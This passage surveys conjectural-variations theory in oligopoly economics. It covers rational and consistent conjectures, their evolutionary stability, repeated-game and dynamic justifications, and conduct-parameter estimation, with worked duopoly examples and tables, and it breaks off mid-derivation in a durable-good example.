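In *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?* (1987), Louis Makowski disputes that optimising firms could generate the conjectured reactions. He argues that rational conjectures work only with the help of an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not itself optimise, which makes them unsuitable for explaining competition between firms that do.

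The standard test of consistency includes such a step. In the version in Kalashnikov, Kalashnykova and Flores Muñiz (2023), *On the Consistency of Conjectural Variations as the Solution of a Two-Stage Game*, one firm temporarily leaves the market and changes its output slightly while the others adjust optimally. The theory doesn't explain why a profit-maximising firm would make that change. Makowski also rejects the widespread claim that Bertrand conjectures, which in the duopoly without costs means a slope of −1, are locally rational. This supports Cournot conjectures only indirectly, by removing an alternative.

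Thomas Lindh's *The inconsistency of consistent conjectures: Coming back to Cournot* (1992) criticises the consistency requirement itself and, as its subtitle indicates, proposes a return to Cournot. Dixon and Somma place Lindh and Makowski among the critics who judge conjectures by the standards of conventional game theory, with perfectly rational players and common knowledge. Dixon and Somma accept that the criticisms are valid by those standards, but propose different standards.

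### Conjectures that spread because they pay

Dixon and Somma distinguish two ways of explaining a belief. An epistemic explanation gives the believer's reasons and evidence. An evolutionary explanation needs only to show that people who hold the belief do better than people who don't, so the belief spreads even if nobody can justify it. A belief can spread among firms when unsuccessful firms copy successful ones, when managers take their ideas to new employers, or when firms with beliefs that lose them money go bankrupt.

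The models that develop this idea follow what Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari called the indirect evolutionary approach in 1992. Evolution acts on the conjectures, while firms choose outputs rationally given their conjectures. When two firms meet, they play the conjectural variations equilibrium for their pair of conjectures, and their actual profits determine which conjectures spread.

Suppose firm 2 is a Cournot firm in the duopoly with a = 1. Its reaction function is y = (1 − x)/4, a straight line that firm 1 cannot change. Firm 1's conjecture r determines its own reaction function, x = (1 − y)/(4 + r), and the equilibrium is where the two lines cross:

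x = 3/(15 + 4r).

A lower r moves the crossing point along firm 2's reaction function, raising firm 1's output and lowering firm 2's. By choosing a conjecture, firm 1 therefore chooses a point on that function. Firm 1's profit along it is 0.75x − 1.75x², which is highest at x = 3/14. Firm 1 produces this output if it conjectures r = −0.25, the slope of firm 2's reaction function. It then earns about 0.0804, compared with 0.0800 when both are Cournot firms, and firm 2's profit drops to 0.0772. This is the Stackelberg outcome with firm 1 as the leader, although the firms choose simultaneously.

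Possajennikov uses a diagram to explain why firm 1's best conjecture equals the slope of firm 2's line. The diagram shows the curves along which firm 1's profit is constant. Firm 1's best point on firm 2's line is where one of these curves just touches it, so the curve and the line have the same slope there. As the first section showed, firm 1's first-order condition makes its conjecture r equal to −(∂π₁/∂x)/(∂π₁/∂y), which is the slope of the constant-profit curve at the point where firm 1 operates. To operate at the best point, firm 1 must therefore hold a conjecture equal to the slope of firm 2's line.

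Firm 2 can improve its position in the same way. If firm 1 holds −0.25, firm 2's best conjecture is −0.2667, and firm 1's best answer to that is about −0.2679. In general the best reply to a rival's conjecture r is −1/(4 + r), and the only value between −1 and 1 that is a best reply to itself is the consistent conjecture. Dixon and Somma's profit formula gives the payoffs for the two main candidates:

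| Firm's own conjecture | Profit against a Cournot rival | Profit against a consistent rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cournot) | 0.0800 | 0.0770 |
| −0.268 (consistent) | 0.0804 | 0.0774 |

Firms that hold the consistent conjecture earn more in both columns, so the conjecture spreads whatever the mix of the two types. Once every firm holds it, each earns 0.0774, less than the 0.0800 each earned when all were Cournot firms. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The advantage is only about half a per cent of profit, so selection would be slow if anything else affected which firms survived.

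### How far selection narrows the field

Dixon and Somma consider a large population of firms that meet in randomly matched pairs, each holding a conjecture from a finite list between −1 and 1. Their only assumption about how conjectures spread is that a conjecture's share of the population grows at a higher rate if its average profit is higher.

One can follow the selection by repeatedly removing conjectures that are never worth holding. With a = 1, the best reply is −1/3 against a rival that holds −1 and −0.2 against a rival that holds +1. Profit has a single peak as a firm's own conjecture varies, so −0.2 earns more than any higher conjecture, and −1/3 more than any lower one, against every rival. The first round therefore leaves the range from −1/3 to −0.2, the second −0.273 to −0.263, and the third −0.2683 to −0.2676. On a finite list, the process stops when the gaps between conjectures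 are too large for further removals. With steps of 0.1, only −0.3 remains, the value nearest to the consistent conjecture.

Dixon and Somma prove that if the list of conjectures is fine enough and all of them are present at the start, every conjecture that survives in the long run is arbitrarily close to the consistent one. A population in which several conjectures earn the same profit is unstable, because a small disturbance lets one of them take over.

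The result fails when firms have no costs. The consistent conjecture is then −1, and any pair that includes a firm with this conjecture sells at a price of zero, so both firms earn nothing. If a few firms with higher conjectures enter a population of firms with the consistent conjecture, they earn nothing against the incumbents but profit when they meet each other. The incumbents never profit, so no conjecture is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to resist every small group of newcomers with a different conjecture.

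Müller and Normann (2005), in *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability*, show that this failure occurs only in a special case. In their quantity-setting model, a firm's price falls by one for each unit of its own output and by θ for each unit of its rival's, where θ is 1 for identical goods and lower for imperfect substitutes. With no costs and θ below 1, the consistent conjecture is −(1 − √(1 − θ²))/θ and is evolutionarily stable. The consistent conjecture is also evolutionarily stable when firms set prices, where it has the same size but is positive.

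For example, let θ be 0.8 and let the highest price anyone will pay be 1. Selection leads to a conjecture of −0.5 if firms set quantities and +0.5 if they set prices, and the price is 0.25 in both cases. Compared with having no conjectures, this lowers each firm's profit from 0.128 to 0.104 when firms set quantities, but raises it when they set prices, as in the price-setting duopoly of the previous section.

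Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann also point out a problem for applied economists, who often estimate a conjecture as a general measure of how competitive an industry is. If evolution is the justification for conjectures, it justifies only one value for each market, so economists can no longer treat the conjecture as a free parameter to fit to the data.

### Other games, and conjectures as strategies

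The tangency argument applies beyond straight lines and markets. Possajennikov proves for two-player games that an evolutionarily stable conjecture must be consistent, as long as it lies inside the permitted range and the equilibrium responds smoothly to it. The converse needs an extra condition, because consistency guarantees only the first-order condition for the best choice. A consistent conjecture could be a minimum, or a local maximum with a higher one elsewhere. It is enough that a player's equilibrium payoff is concave (curving downwards throughout) in its own conjecture.

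Possajennikov (2016), in *Evolution of Consistent Conjectures in Semi-Aggregative Representation of Games*, extends the necessary condition to games with many different players, such as contests and contributions to public goods. Each role in the game has its own large population, and only a consistent conjecture can be stable in a role, whatever the players in other roles believe. With the Cournot rival above, for example, firm 1's conjecture of −0.25 correctly gives the slope of firm 2's reaction function, even though firm 2's conjecture of zero is wrong about firm 1, whose reaction function has a slope of −0.267.

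Kalashnikov and colleagues reach a similar result without evolution. They define a game in which each firm's strategy is its conjecture about how much the market price falls per unit of its own output. Each firm's payoff is its profit in the equilibrium that the conjectures produce. In the duopoly with a = 1, the conjectured price fall per unit is 1 + r, which is 0.732 for a consistent firm and 1 for a Cournot firm.

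They prove that every Nash equilibrium of this game consists of consistent conjectures, for any number of firms with rising marginal costs. The game may have no equilibrium, since a firm can choose an arbitrarily large number. If costs are quadratic and demand either is concave or has a slope that changes slowly enough, every set of consistent conjectures is also a Nash equilibrium.

Kalashnikov and colleagues treat this as further support for consistency. It has a weakness as an answer to Makowski, because a rational firm that chose its conjecture in this game would knowingly choose a false belief. Dixon and Somma avoid the problem by treating their own version of the game as purely hypothetical, a device for finding where evolution leads. A rational firm could still get the same benefit by openly committing to act as if it held the conjecture, for instance through instructions to a manager,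 without anyone having to believe anything about reactions.

### What rivals can see, and whom they meet

A commitment is useful only if the other side knows about it. Müller and Normann assume that firms know each other's conjectures whenever they compete, as does Possajennikov in a two-player model. Dixon and Somma build this assumption into their payoffs, since each pair of firms produces where their reaction functions cross.

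The evolutionary result reverses if conjectures are hidden. Suppose nearly all firms are Cournot firms, and one with a conjecture of −0.25 enters unnoticed. Its rival takes it for another Cournot firm and produces the usual 0.2. The newcomer produces 0.2133 and earns 0.0796, while everyone else earns 0.0800. In a population of consistent firms, an unnoticed Cournot firm would produce 0.1972 and earn 0.07775, while the others earn 0.07735. This second set of figures also appeared at the start of the section, where firm 1 gained by cutting its output. Selection among hidden conjectures favours Cournot because the rival cannot react, which is also the critics' reason for favouring it.

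The evolutionary reply therefore brings back a reaction, because a rival can respond to the kind of firm it is facing, though not to the output that firm has just chosen. If firms differ in their conjectures, then across many meetings a firm's higher output goes with a lower output from its rival, at the rate given by the consistent conjecture. The firm's only mistake is to apply that rate to a change in its output within a single meeting.

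Which conjectures can be stable also depends on the size of the population. Possajennikov's 2015 paper covers aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own action and a total, such as the output of the whole market. If groups form at random from an infinite population, only consistent conjectures can be stable. If the population is finite and all its members play in the same game, the only conjecture that can be stable is that one's own action does not change the total. For two firms, this is a conjecture of −1, which leads to price-taking.

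The finite and infinite cases differ in whom a firm has to beat. In the duopoly with a = 1, a firm with a conjecture of −1 earns 0.0744 against a Cournot rival, which earns 0.0661. In a large population this newcomer fails, because most Cournot firms meet each other and earn 0.0800. The newcomer lowers its own profit but lowers its rival's by more, so if these two firms are the whole population, the rival will copy it. The newcomer would also out-earn a consistent rival, by 0.0718 to 0.0666. Once both firms adopt −1, each earns only 0.0625. A few firms that watch and imitate each other in one market fit the finite case better than the infinite one, so selection in a real oligopoly could easily fail to produce the consistent conjecture.

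### When players learn from data

So far, each player has held one fixed belief. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (2020, last revised September 2025), He and Libgober ask which beliefs survive when players also learn. Each player has a model of the world, which is the set of beliefs it is willing to consider. It adopts the belief in that set that best fits its observations and plays optimally given that belief. A model is misspecified if it excludes the truth. Players from two groups with different models meet in pairs and can tell which group an opponent belongs to. A model becomes more common if the players who hold it earn higher actual payoffs.

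Errors other than a wrong conjecture about reactions can also succeed in such a setting. In the duopoly with a = 1, a firm with a conjecture of −0.25 behaves like one that treats its rival's output as fixed but believes that the market price falls by 0.75 per unit of its own output, when it actually falls by 1. The profits are the same, so selection cannot distinguish a mistake about rivals from a mistake about demand. Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober use misperceived demand in a Cournot duopoly as one of their applications. Müller and Normann mention work by Thomas Gehrig, Werner Güth and René Levínský in which beliefs about demand do not evolve towards the truth when a market has finitely many competitors. Selection favours beliefs that commit a player to profitable behaviour, and the most profitable conjecture happens to match the slope of the rival's reaction function.

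In He and Libgober's model, players face one of several possible games without being told which, so a fixed belief may be too rigid. In the example with θ = 0.8, the conjecture of −0.5 succeeds when firms set quantities. If they set prices instead, it would make a firm price too low and earn less than a firm with no conjecture.

They identify conditions under which players with a single fixed belief cannot outperform players with the correct model across all the games, although players who draw inferences from data using a misspecified model can. The most effective invaders have an "illusion of control", attributing the outcome entirely to their own action and ignoring the opponent's. By fitting this wrong model to the data from each game, these players arrive at the best commitment for that game against a correctly informed opponent. A constant conjecture cannot adapt in this way, so the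 evolutionary case for it is strongest when players keep meeting in the same kind of market.

Learning also makes a belief's success depend on how common it is. With fixed beliefs, a model that does better against both kinds of opponent does better however common it is, as the consistent conjecture did in the table above. He and Libgober show that this can fail when players learn, because meetings within a group produce different data, and so different beliefs, from meetings between groups. A model can do worse against every type of opponent while rare and still earn more on average once dominant. In another of their applications, correct and mistaken reasoners coexist in stable proportions, whereas Dixon and Somma's mixed populations always break down.

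## Can a fixed conjecture stand in for repeated play?

Real competitors usually meet many times, so a one-shot model with a conjecture may serve as shorthand for a longer interaction in which they do react to each other. Economists call this a reduced form, because a single number replaces a process that the model leaves out. Müller and Normann quote Hamid Sabourian, who calls it a "short cut".

Almost any pair of outputs is a CVE for some pair of conjectures, as the first section showed, so finding conjectures that reproduce the outputs of a dynamic game shows little. A fixed conjecture is a useful shorthand for repeated play only if it still gives the correct outputs after demand or costs change.

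### Collusion backed by punishment

Cabral (1995), in *Conjectural variations as a reduced form*, studies firms that choose quantities in an infinitely repeated game. The firms restrict output, and if one produces more than its share, the others produce so much that it can earn no profit. This minimax punishment holds the firm to the lowest profit its rivals can force on it when it responds optimally. Pfaffermayr (1999), in *Conjectural Variation Models and Supergames with Price-Competition in a Differentiated Product Oligopoly*, describes a punishment that lasts one period, after which the firms return to restricting output. In Escrihuela-Villar's (2015) account, *A Note on the Equivalence of the Conjectural Variations Solution*, the punishment can last for any fixed number of periods.

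The zero-cost duopoly, where the price is 1 − x − y, shows how this leads to a conjecture. In a punishment period each firm produces 1 and the price is zero. The threat is credible because neither firm can earn anything by producing less while the other produces 1.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of profit next period, and let z = 1 − y be the price if firm 1 sold nothing. The most firm 1 can earn by cheating is z²/4, from an output of z/2, and it then earns nothing in the next period. If it keeps to its agreed output x, it earns x(z − x) in both periods. Firm 1 therefore has no reason to cheat if

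z²/4 ≤ (1 + δ) · x(z − x).

Cabral picks the equilibrium with the highest total profit, so the firms cut output until this condition only just holds. A firm with conjecture r produces x = z/(2 + r). Putting this into the condition gives

r² = 4δ(1 + r), and so r = 2δ + 2√(δ + δ²).

| Discount factor δ | Matching conjecture r | Output of each firm | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
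| 0.01 | 0.221 | 0.310 | 0.379 |
| 0.05 | 0.558 | 0.281 | 0.438 |
| 0.10 | 0.863 | 0.259 | 0.482 |
| 0.125 or more | 1 | 0.250 | 0.500 |

With δ = 0.05, for example, each firm earns 0.1231 per period. A firm that cheated would earn 0.1292, and the extra 0.006 equals the discounted value of what it would lose next period. When δ is at least 1/8, the firms can sustain the monopoly outcome and have no reason to cut output further.

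These discount factors are very low. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ = 1/8 means that a rival takes about 22 years to respond, so any two firms that respond faster can act as a monopoly. Intermediate conjectures are more plausible with more firms. With n firms, the same equation holds for the expected change in all rivals' combined output, and the firms can act as a monopoly only if δ is at least (n − 1)²/4n. For five firms the minimum is 0.8, which corresponds to a delay of a little over two years.

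The conjecture also depends on which equilibrium the firms play. With δ = 0.05, the same punishments can support any conjecture from −0.358 to 0.558, and so any price from 0.243 to 0.438. Pfaffermayr, whose model makes the same selection, warns that one can infer nothing about the repeated game from an estimated conjecture without a theory of which equilibrium firms choose.

The conjecture also misdescribes what the firms do. If a firm produced one unit too many, the price would collapse in the next period, whereas under the conjecture its rival would add 0.558 of a unit. Müller and Normann therefore regard results of this kind as justifying the outcome but not the belief.

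Kitti's *Osborne’s Cartel Maintaining Rule Revisited* studies a milder threat that is closer to the conjecture. Firms respond to a deviation from the cartel point by raising total output in proportion to the deviation. This is an equilibrium if deviations are bounded and the response is steep enough. In the zero-cost duopoly, suppose that firm 1 slightly exceeds the monopoly output for one period and firm 2 responds a period later with g units for each excess unit. Discounted by one period, the response counts as δg, so g must be at least 1/δ to deter firm 1. Because the actual reaction is delayed, it has to be steeper than the conjecture of 1 that it replaces.

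Punishment also leads to positive conjectures outside oligopoly. Itaya and Okamura (2003), in *Conjectural Variations and Voluntary Public Good Provision in a Repeated Game Setting*, derive them for people who contribute repeatedly to a public good. The conjectures are positive whenever people care at all about the future, and they rise with the discount factor.

### Output that is costly to change

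Firms can also react to each other without threats. Dockner (1992), in *A Dynamic Theory of Conjectural Variations*, responds to James Friedman's complaint that conjectural models are not really dynamic and have firms maximise a single period's profit. In Dockner's duopoly, firms maximise discounted profit over an infinite future. They also pay a cost to change output, such as the cost of expanding a plant, and it rises with the speed of the change.

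The outcome depends on what kind of plan the firms use. If each firm commits at the start to a complete path of future output, neither can react to the other, and output settles at the Cournot level. If firms use feedback strategies, each sets its rate of change according to both firms' current outputs. With linear demand and quadratic costs, firm 2's rule is a straight line:

rate of change of y = constant − Ay − Bx,

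where A and B are positive numbers that come from solving the game. Output then settles at a steady state that is also a CVE of the one-shot game, with the conjecture

r = −B/(ρ + A),

where ρ is the rate at which firms discount future profit.

If firm 1 raises its output by one unit above the steady state and keeps it there, firm 2's output falls gradually until it is B/A lower. The average reduction over all future time, with later dates discounted at rate ρ, is B/(ρ + A). The conjecture in this formula can therefore be read as the rival's average response, with the small early reductions weighted more heavily than the larger later ones.

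The response is negative because firm 1's extra output lowers the price, which makes firm 2's last units less profitable. Each firm knows that if it expands, the other will cut its output, so both produce more than under Cournot and the price is lower. For the duopoly with costs x² and y², an adjustment cost of 0.125 times the squared rate of change, and ρ = 0.2, Dockner's equations give A = 3.84, B = 0.51 and a conjecture of −0.126. Each firm produces 0.205 and the price is 0.590, compared with 0.2 and 0.6 under Cournot.

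Dockner proves that the conjecture always lies between the static consistent value, here −0.268, and zero. It approaches zero as firms become very impatient or adjustment becomes very expensive. At the other extreme, it does not approach −0.268 but reaches only about −0.130 in this example, however cheap adjustment becomes. Firm 2 expects firm 1 to drift back towards the steady state, so a full response is not worth the cost. The next section covers whether such a conjecture counts as correct inside the dynamic game.

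Dockner lists models with sticky prices, capacity investment and alternating moves that also produce more competition than Cournot. In another, by Michael Riordan, firms see only the price. If one firm raises its output, its rivals take the lower price as a sign of weak demand and cut their own output in the next period.

The sign is not always negative. In *Strategic incentives in dynamic duopoly*, Jun and Vives (2004) find that with adjustment costs the incentive depends on whether an increase in a firm's own state variable, such as its output, helps or hurts the rival, and on whether firms respond to each other over time in the same or the opposite direction. The conjecture also need not be unique. Itaya and Shimomura (2001) study contributions to a public good over time and find that nonlinear feedback rules may support uncountably many conjectures, some of them positive.

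The matching conjecture therefore depends on what happens between periods. For the zero-cost duopoly, it is +0.558 if the firms punish cheating and δ is 0.05, but −0.291 if they face the adjustment cost and discount rate of the Dockner example. An economist who uses a fixed conjecture still has to know whether the firms are colluding or competing for market share.

### What changes when demand or costs change

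Both linear models pass the simplest version of the test. Suppose the price in Cabral's game is a − x − y and each unit costs c. Then z becomes a − c − y, but the equation for r stays the same. In Dockner's model, a and c affect only the constant in the feedback rule, so r does not depend on them. Both firms therefore have the same r even if one has a higher unit cost. If a government introduces a permanent per-unit tax, a static model with the old conjecture correctly predicts where outputs will settle, though not how long they will take to get there.

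Other changes alter the conjecture itself. Suppose new equipment removes the rising marginal cost in the Dockner example, so the firms produce at no cost but still pay to adjust. The conjecture moves from −0.126 to −0.291 and the price falls to 0.262. A model that kept the old conjecture would predict a price of 0.304. The conjecture also depends on ρ, so a lasting change in interest rates would shift it.

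Pfaffermayr finds that even a change in unit cost can change a firm's conjecture. In his repeated game, firms selling imperfect substitutes set prices and use the most effective punishment available, in which a firm that cheats must join the others in one period of very low prices before they all return to high prices. The condition for not cheating is then no longer linear, and each firm's conjecture depends on both firms' costs.

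In his numerical example, the highest price anyone will pay is 1, the substitution parameter θ is 0.75, both firms have a unit cost of 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.2. Each firm's conjecture about the other's price is 0.72. If firm 2's cost rises to 0.7, the conjectures become 0.53 for firm 1 and 0.82 for firm 2, because firm 1, now the lower-cost firm, has more to gain from cheating and less to lose from punishment.

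| | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cost increase | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| After it, in the repeated game | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| After it, with both conjectures fixed at 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Pfaffermayr considers the fixed conjecture a reasonable approximation. It does predict the level of prices reasonably well, but it is much less accurate about the effect of the change, which is what someone assessing a policy wants to know. Firm 1's price rises by 0.02, but the fixed conjecture predicts a rise of 0.04.

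The discount factor in this model also includes market growth and the risk of bankruptcy, since both affect how much future profit is worth. Halving the discount factor from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the conjecture of two equal firms from 0.72 to 0.46. A policy that made firms less confident of surviving would therefore weaken collusion, an effect that a model with a fixed conjecture leaves out.

### Measuring conduct from shifts in demand

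Economists who study real industries have relied on the shorthand most. Iwata (1974), in *Measurement of Conjectural Variations in Oligopoly*, proposed a way to measure the conjecture numerically and test statistically whether it equals a particular value. Hollway traces the empirical literature on conjectures and market power to that paper.

Most later studies estimate a conduct parameter, m, for the industry as a whole:

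price − marginal cost = m × (slope of demand) × (total output).

In a duopoly where both firms hold the same conjecture r, m equals (1 + r)/2, which is 0 under perfect competition, 1/2 under Cournot and 1 under joint monopoly.

Economists can rarely observe marginal cost, so they have to infer m from how prices and outputs move. If marginal cost is constant, price rises with total output as demand grows, and the rise is steeper the larger m is. But a steep rise could also occur because marginal cost itself increases with output. Timothy Bresnahan and Lawrence Lau showed in 1982 how to separate the two explanations by using changes in the slope of demand. A steeper demand curve raises the markup of firms with market power, but it makes no difference to price-takers at a given output.

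The method assumes that m stays constant as demand changes. *Conduct parameters and the measurement of market power* (Corts, 1999) shows analytically and in simulations that this assumption can cause severe error in a dynamic oligopoly. In Genesove and Mullin's account of Corts's argument, the estimate measures how the markup responds to a change in demand, whereas market power depends on the size of the markup.

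The repeated duopoly makes the difference easy to see. Let the price be a − x − y, where a is either 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance in each period, and let the firms observe a before they choose their outputs. The gain from cheating depends on demand today. The punishment costs the firm its average future profit, which is the same whatever demand is today. Call its discounted value K. The gain from cheating is (a − 3x)²/4, and setting this equal to K gives

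x = (a − 2√K)/3, with a price of (a + 4√K)/3.

When a rises by one unit, the price therefore rises by 1/3 and total output by 2/3. The ratio of the price change to the output change is 1/2, the same as for Cournot firms, and does not depend on K. The figures for δ = 0.05 are as follows.

| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 0.495 | 0.628 |
| Price | 0.405 | 0.472 |
| True conduct parameter | 0.82 | 0.75 |
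| Estimated conduct parameter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True marginal cost | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated marginal cost | 0.158 | 0.158 |

The firms have no costs, and their price is well above the Cournot level, towards the monopoly level. But an economist with these data would conclude that they were Cournot competitors with a marginal cost of 0.158. The collusive part of the price barely moves with demand, so the method counts it as a cost. According to Puller, such underestimates of market power are typical when firms collude as well as they can on a price between the Cournot and monopoly levels.

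The error arises because the demand shifts are temporary. If the demand parameter *a* changed permanently, future profits would change with it, the conjecture would stay at 0.558, and the method would correctly find a conduct parameter of 0.78. The fixed conjecture therefore works for permanent demand changes but fails for temporary ones, even in the same market with the same firms. An economist needs to know how long the firms expected each change to last, which data on prices and quantities do not show directly.

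### Replies to Corts

Direct evidence on costs would reveal the error in this example, because a marginal cost of zero implies the true markup. Genesove and Mullin note that early studies used conduct estimates alongside cost data, but later ones often used them instead of cost data. They add that the method usually assumes a particular shape for the demand curve, which further restricts the relationship between price and marginal cost. Assuming the wrong shape can therefore produce a wrong estimate even if the firms' behaviour is static.

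Puller keeps the conduct parameter but derives a more general equation for estimating it, which remains valid when firms collude efficiently. This corrects the measurement of conduct, but the parameter can still change, so predicting a policy's effects from the estimate still requires an argument that the policy would leave conduct unchanged.

Fan and Sullivan (2019) replace the conduct parameter with a model based on repeated games. They estimate weights on each opponent's profit and on the profit that the opponent could make by deviating, and these weights change with market conditions. The model is compatible with several repeated games, so the economist need not know which one the firms are playing. Fan and Sullivan found only one example in which it is equivalent to the conduct parameter model, and that equivalence requires identical products, identical firms and linear demand.

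Escrihuela-Villar reinterprets the conjecture as a weight on rivals' profits. Each firm expects no reaction, but maximises its own profit plus α times the average profit of its rivals. In a symmetric quantity-setting oligopoly, this gives the same outputs as a conjecture of α about rivals' combined output. An estimated conjecture can then describe how much firms care about each other's profits, without attributing a false belief to them. The equivalence depends on the firms being identical, because in a duopolist's first-order condition the conjecture multiplies the firm's own output, while the profit weight multiplies its rival's. The reinterpretation also does not ensure that the number stays constant when demand changes.

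Applied economists still use conduct parameters to place an industry between competition and monopoly, and data on individual firms let them compare price-setting with quantity-setting behaviour. The method survives partly because the alternatives also have problems. In *Oligopoly Problem Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, Farrell considers a market of 100 equal firms in which one cuts its price. If the others did not respond, each would lose ten of its 990 units of sales to that firm. Farrell says there is no unique rigorous answer to how they would respond. One-shot models assume that they do not respond, while repeated-game models allow almost any response.

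## What does consistency mean when the game has a changing state?

In many dynamic games, today's actions change the conditions under which everyone acts tomorrow. Two countries that fish the same waters leave fewer fish for next year, for example. Game theorists use the word "state" for a variable, such as the stock of fish, that carries these effects forward. If s is the state and x and y are the two players' actions, a rule of motion gives the next period's state:

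s(t + 1) = f(s(t), x(t), y(t)).

Each player maximises the sum of its payoffs over all periods, and each period's payoff can depend on the state as well as the actions. A repeated game is the special case in which the state never changes.

A player who observes the state can respond to it, so a conjecture about that response can be right or wrong about what the player actually does. In a one-shot game, the conjectured reaction never happens.

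### Open-loop plans and feedback strategies

An open-loop plan fixes all of a player's future actions at the start, as a function of time. A feedback strategy is a rule that sets each action according to the state at that moment. The two can produce different equilibria even when nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose two firms produce a durable good at no cost and sell it for two years. In each year the price is s − x − y, where x and y are the quantities the two firms sell that year. In the first year s is 1. Customers who buy in the first year don't buy again, so in the second year s falls to 1 − x₁ − y₁, where the subscripts stand for years. Assume that customers don't wait for lower prices and that firms don't discount the second year's profit.

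With open-loop plans, firm 1 treats both of firm 2's outputs as fixed. An extra sale in the first year lowers the second year's price by one unit, which costs firm 1 its second-year output x₂. Its first-year condition is

1 − 2x₁ − y₁ − x₂ = 0.

With feedback strategies, each firm observes s and then plays the Cournot equilibrium of the second year, producing s/3. Selling one more unit in the first year lowers s by one unit, but the rival then cuts its output by a third of a unit. For a given output of firm 1, the second-year price therefore falls by only two-thirds of a unit, and the last term of the condition becomes −(2/3)x₂. Each firm sells more in the first year because its rival's cut in output will offset part of the fall in price.

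| Equilibrium | Each firm's output, year 1 | Price, year 1 | Each firm's output, year 2 | Price, year 2 | Each firm's total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 0.286 | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Feedback | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.136 |

The open-loop plans are best replies to each other at the start, but no longer are if a firm makes a mistake in the first year. The feedback rules remain best replies at every level of s.

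Tidball compares open-loop and feedback play for a public good, such as a shared stock of knowledge, that n people build up and that decays at rate d. Here v is one person's marginal benefit from the stock, and ρ is the discount rate. In an open-loop steady state, a contribution of one unit is worth v/(ρ + d) in future benefits. With feedback strategies it is worth v/(ρ + d − (n − 1)g), where g is the change in each other person's contribution per unit of stock. (Tidball's slide omits ρ from the second formula.) If others contribute less when the stock is high, g is negative and contributing is worth less than in the open-loop case.

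According to *More Information is Not Always Better* (2025), it is well known that open-loop and feedback equilibria often lead to very different paths when the players' interests are not exactly opposed. But in some zero-sum games with linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs, the path of the feedback equilibrium is also an open-loop equilibrium.

### What a conjecture can depend on

The simplest conjecture in a dynamic game is that the rival will follow a fixed schedule of actions. A player might instead expect the rival to respond to the state, to both players' actions in the previous period, or even to the player's current action.

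Laitner (1980), in *"Rational" Duopoly Equilibria*, kept the last of these possibilities. In his discrete-time model, a firm expects its rival's current output to depend on the firm's own current output and on both firms' outputs in the previous period. These conjectures are consistent if they correctly predict the rival's reactions. In static models, Laitner finds that many pairs of outputs meet this test, but only one firm can be accurate, because if it is right about how its rival reacts, the rival's reactions cannot come from equally rational calculations. This is probably because, as Hollway noticed in Bowley's model, a firm that has replaced its rival's output with a conjecture no longer reacts to anything. The dynamic model still has too many solutions.

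Friedman (1968), in *Reaction Functions and the Theory of Duopoly*, had earlier avoided simultaneous reactions by adding a delay. In an infinitely repeated game, each firm expects its rival's next output to be a fixed function of both firms' present outputs. Given that function, the firm solves an ordinary planning problem, and its optimal rule also depends on the previous period's outputs. The conjectures are consistent if each firm's optimal rule is the one its rival expected. Friedman called this a reaction function equilibrium.

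Cournot play in every period satisfies this test, because a firm that expects its rival to produce the Cournot output whatever happens can do no better than produce it too. Jean-Marie and Tidball (2005), in *Consistent Conjectures, Equilibria and Dynamic Games*, report that nobody had found another concrete example. They conclude that repeating the static Nash equilibrium is the only solution in Cournot's and Bertrand's duopolies when the firms are identical and have straight-line conjectures. *Consistent Conjectures in Dynamic Settings* (Figuières, Jean-Marie and colleagues, 2004) gives the detailed linear-quadratic analysis.

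There are other examples if conjectures can be discontinuous. In the zero-cost duopoly of the previous section, with a discount factor of 0.05, suppose each firm produces 0.29 if last period both firms produced 0.29 or both produced 1, and produces 1 otherwise. A firm that expects its rival to follow this rule does best by following it too. Cheating earns 0.126 in one period and nothing in the next, whereas complying earns 0.122 in both, and refusing to produce 1 during a punishment only prolongs it. Both firms' conjectures are then correct and both earn more than under Cournot, so Friedman's test alone does not rule out collusion.

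Chaim Fershtman and Morton Kamien made the state the basis of the conjecture in *Conjectural equilibrium and strategy spaces in differential games* (1985). A differential game is a dynamic game in continuous time. In theirs, which has a finite horizon, each player expects every other player's action to be a function of the current state, and all players hold the same conjecture about any given player. As Jean-Marie and Tidball recount, Fershtman and Kamien proposed a weaker and a stronger test:

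- **Weaker test:** the actions that players expect must match the actions they choose, starting from one given initial state. Every open-loop Nash equilibrium passes. Everything that passes is a Nash equilibrium in strategies that can use time, the current state and the initial state.
- **Stronger test:** the match must hold from every initial state. The equilibria that pass are exactly the feedback Nash equilibria.

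Fershtman and Kamien also considered "complete" conjectures, in which the rival's action depends on both the state and the player's own current action. They applied them to a duopoly in which the price is the state and adjusts gradually to the firms' outputs. If neither firm expects a response to its current output, the result is the feedback Nash equilibrium. If each expects the other to match any change one for one, the price settles at the monopoly level, as it does in the static model when r = +1.

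### Four degrees of consistency

Jean-Marie and Tidball carry these ideas over to discrete time and separate four requirements.

| Requirement | What must match | Starting from |
|---|---|---|
| State-consistency | The expected and actual paths of the state | Every initial state |
| Weak control-consistency | The expected and actual actions | One given initial state |
| Control-consistency | The expected and actual actions | Every initial state |
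| Feedback-consistency | The whole rule that others expect and the player's optimal rule | Every state in every period |

State-consistency allows errors about individual players' actions if those errors cancel out. If three people fish from one stock, the first may overestimate the second's catch and underestimate the third's by the same amount, and still predict the stock correctly. Jean-Marie and Tidball still consider this test natural when players can see the state but not each other's actions. A player who predicts everyone's actions correctly also predicts the state correctly, provided that the rule of motion gives a unique path.

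The durable-good duopoly shows how much the weak test leaves open. Suppose each firm expects its rival's second-year output to be

y₂ = ȳ + m(s − s̄),

where ȳ and s̄ are the output and the state that actually occur in equilibrium. The conjecture is correct on that path whatever the slope m is. But m affects how much a firm expects to lose from selling more in the first year, and each firm's first-year output works out as

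x₁ = (2 + m)/(7 + 2m).

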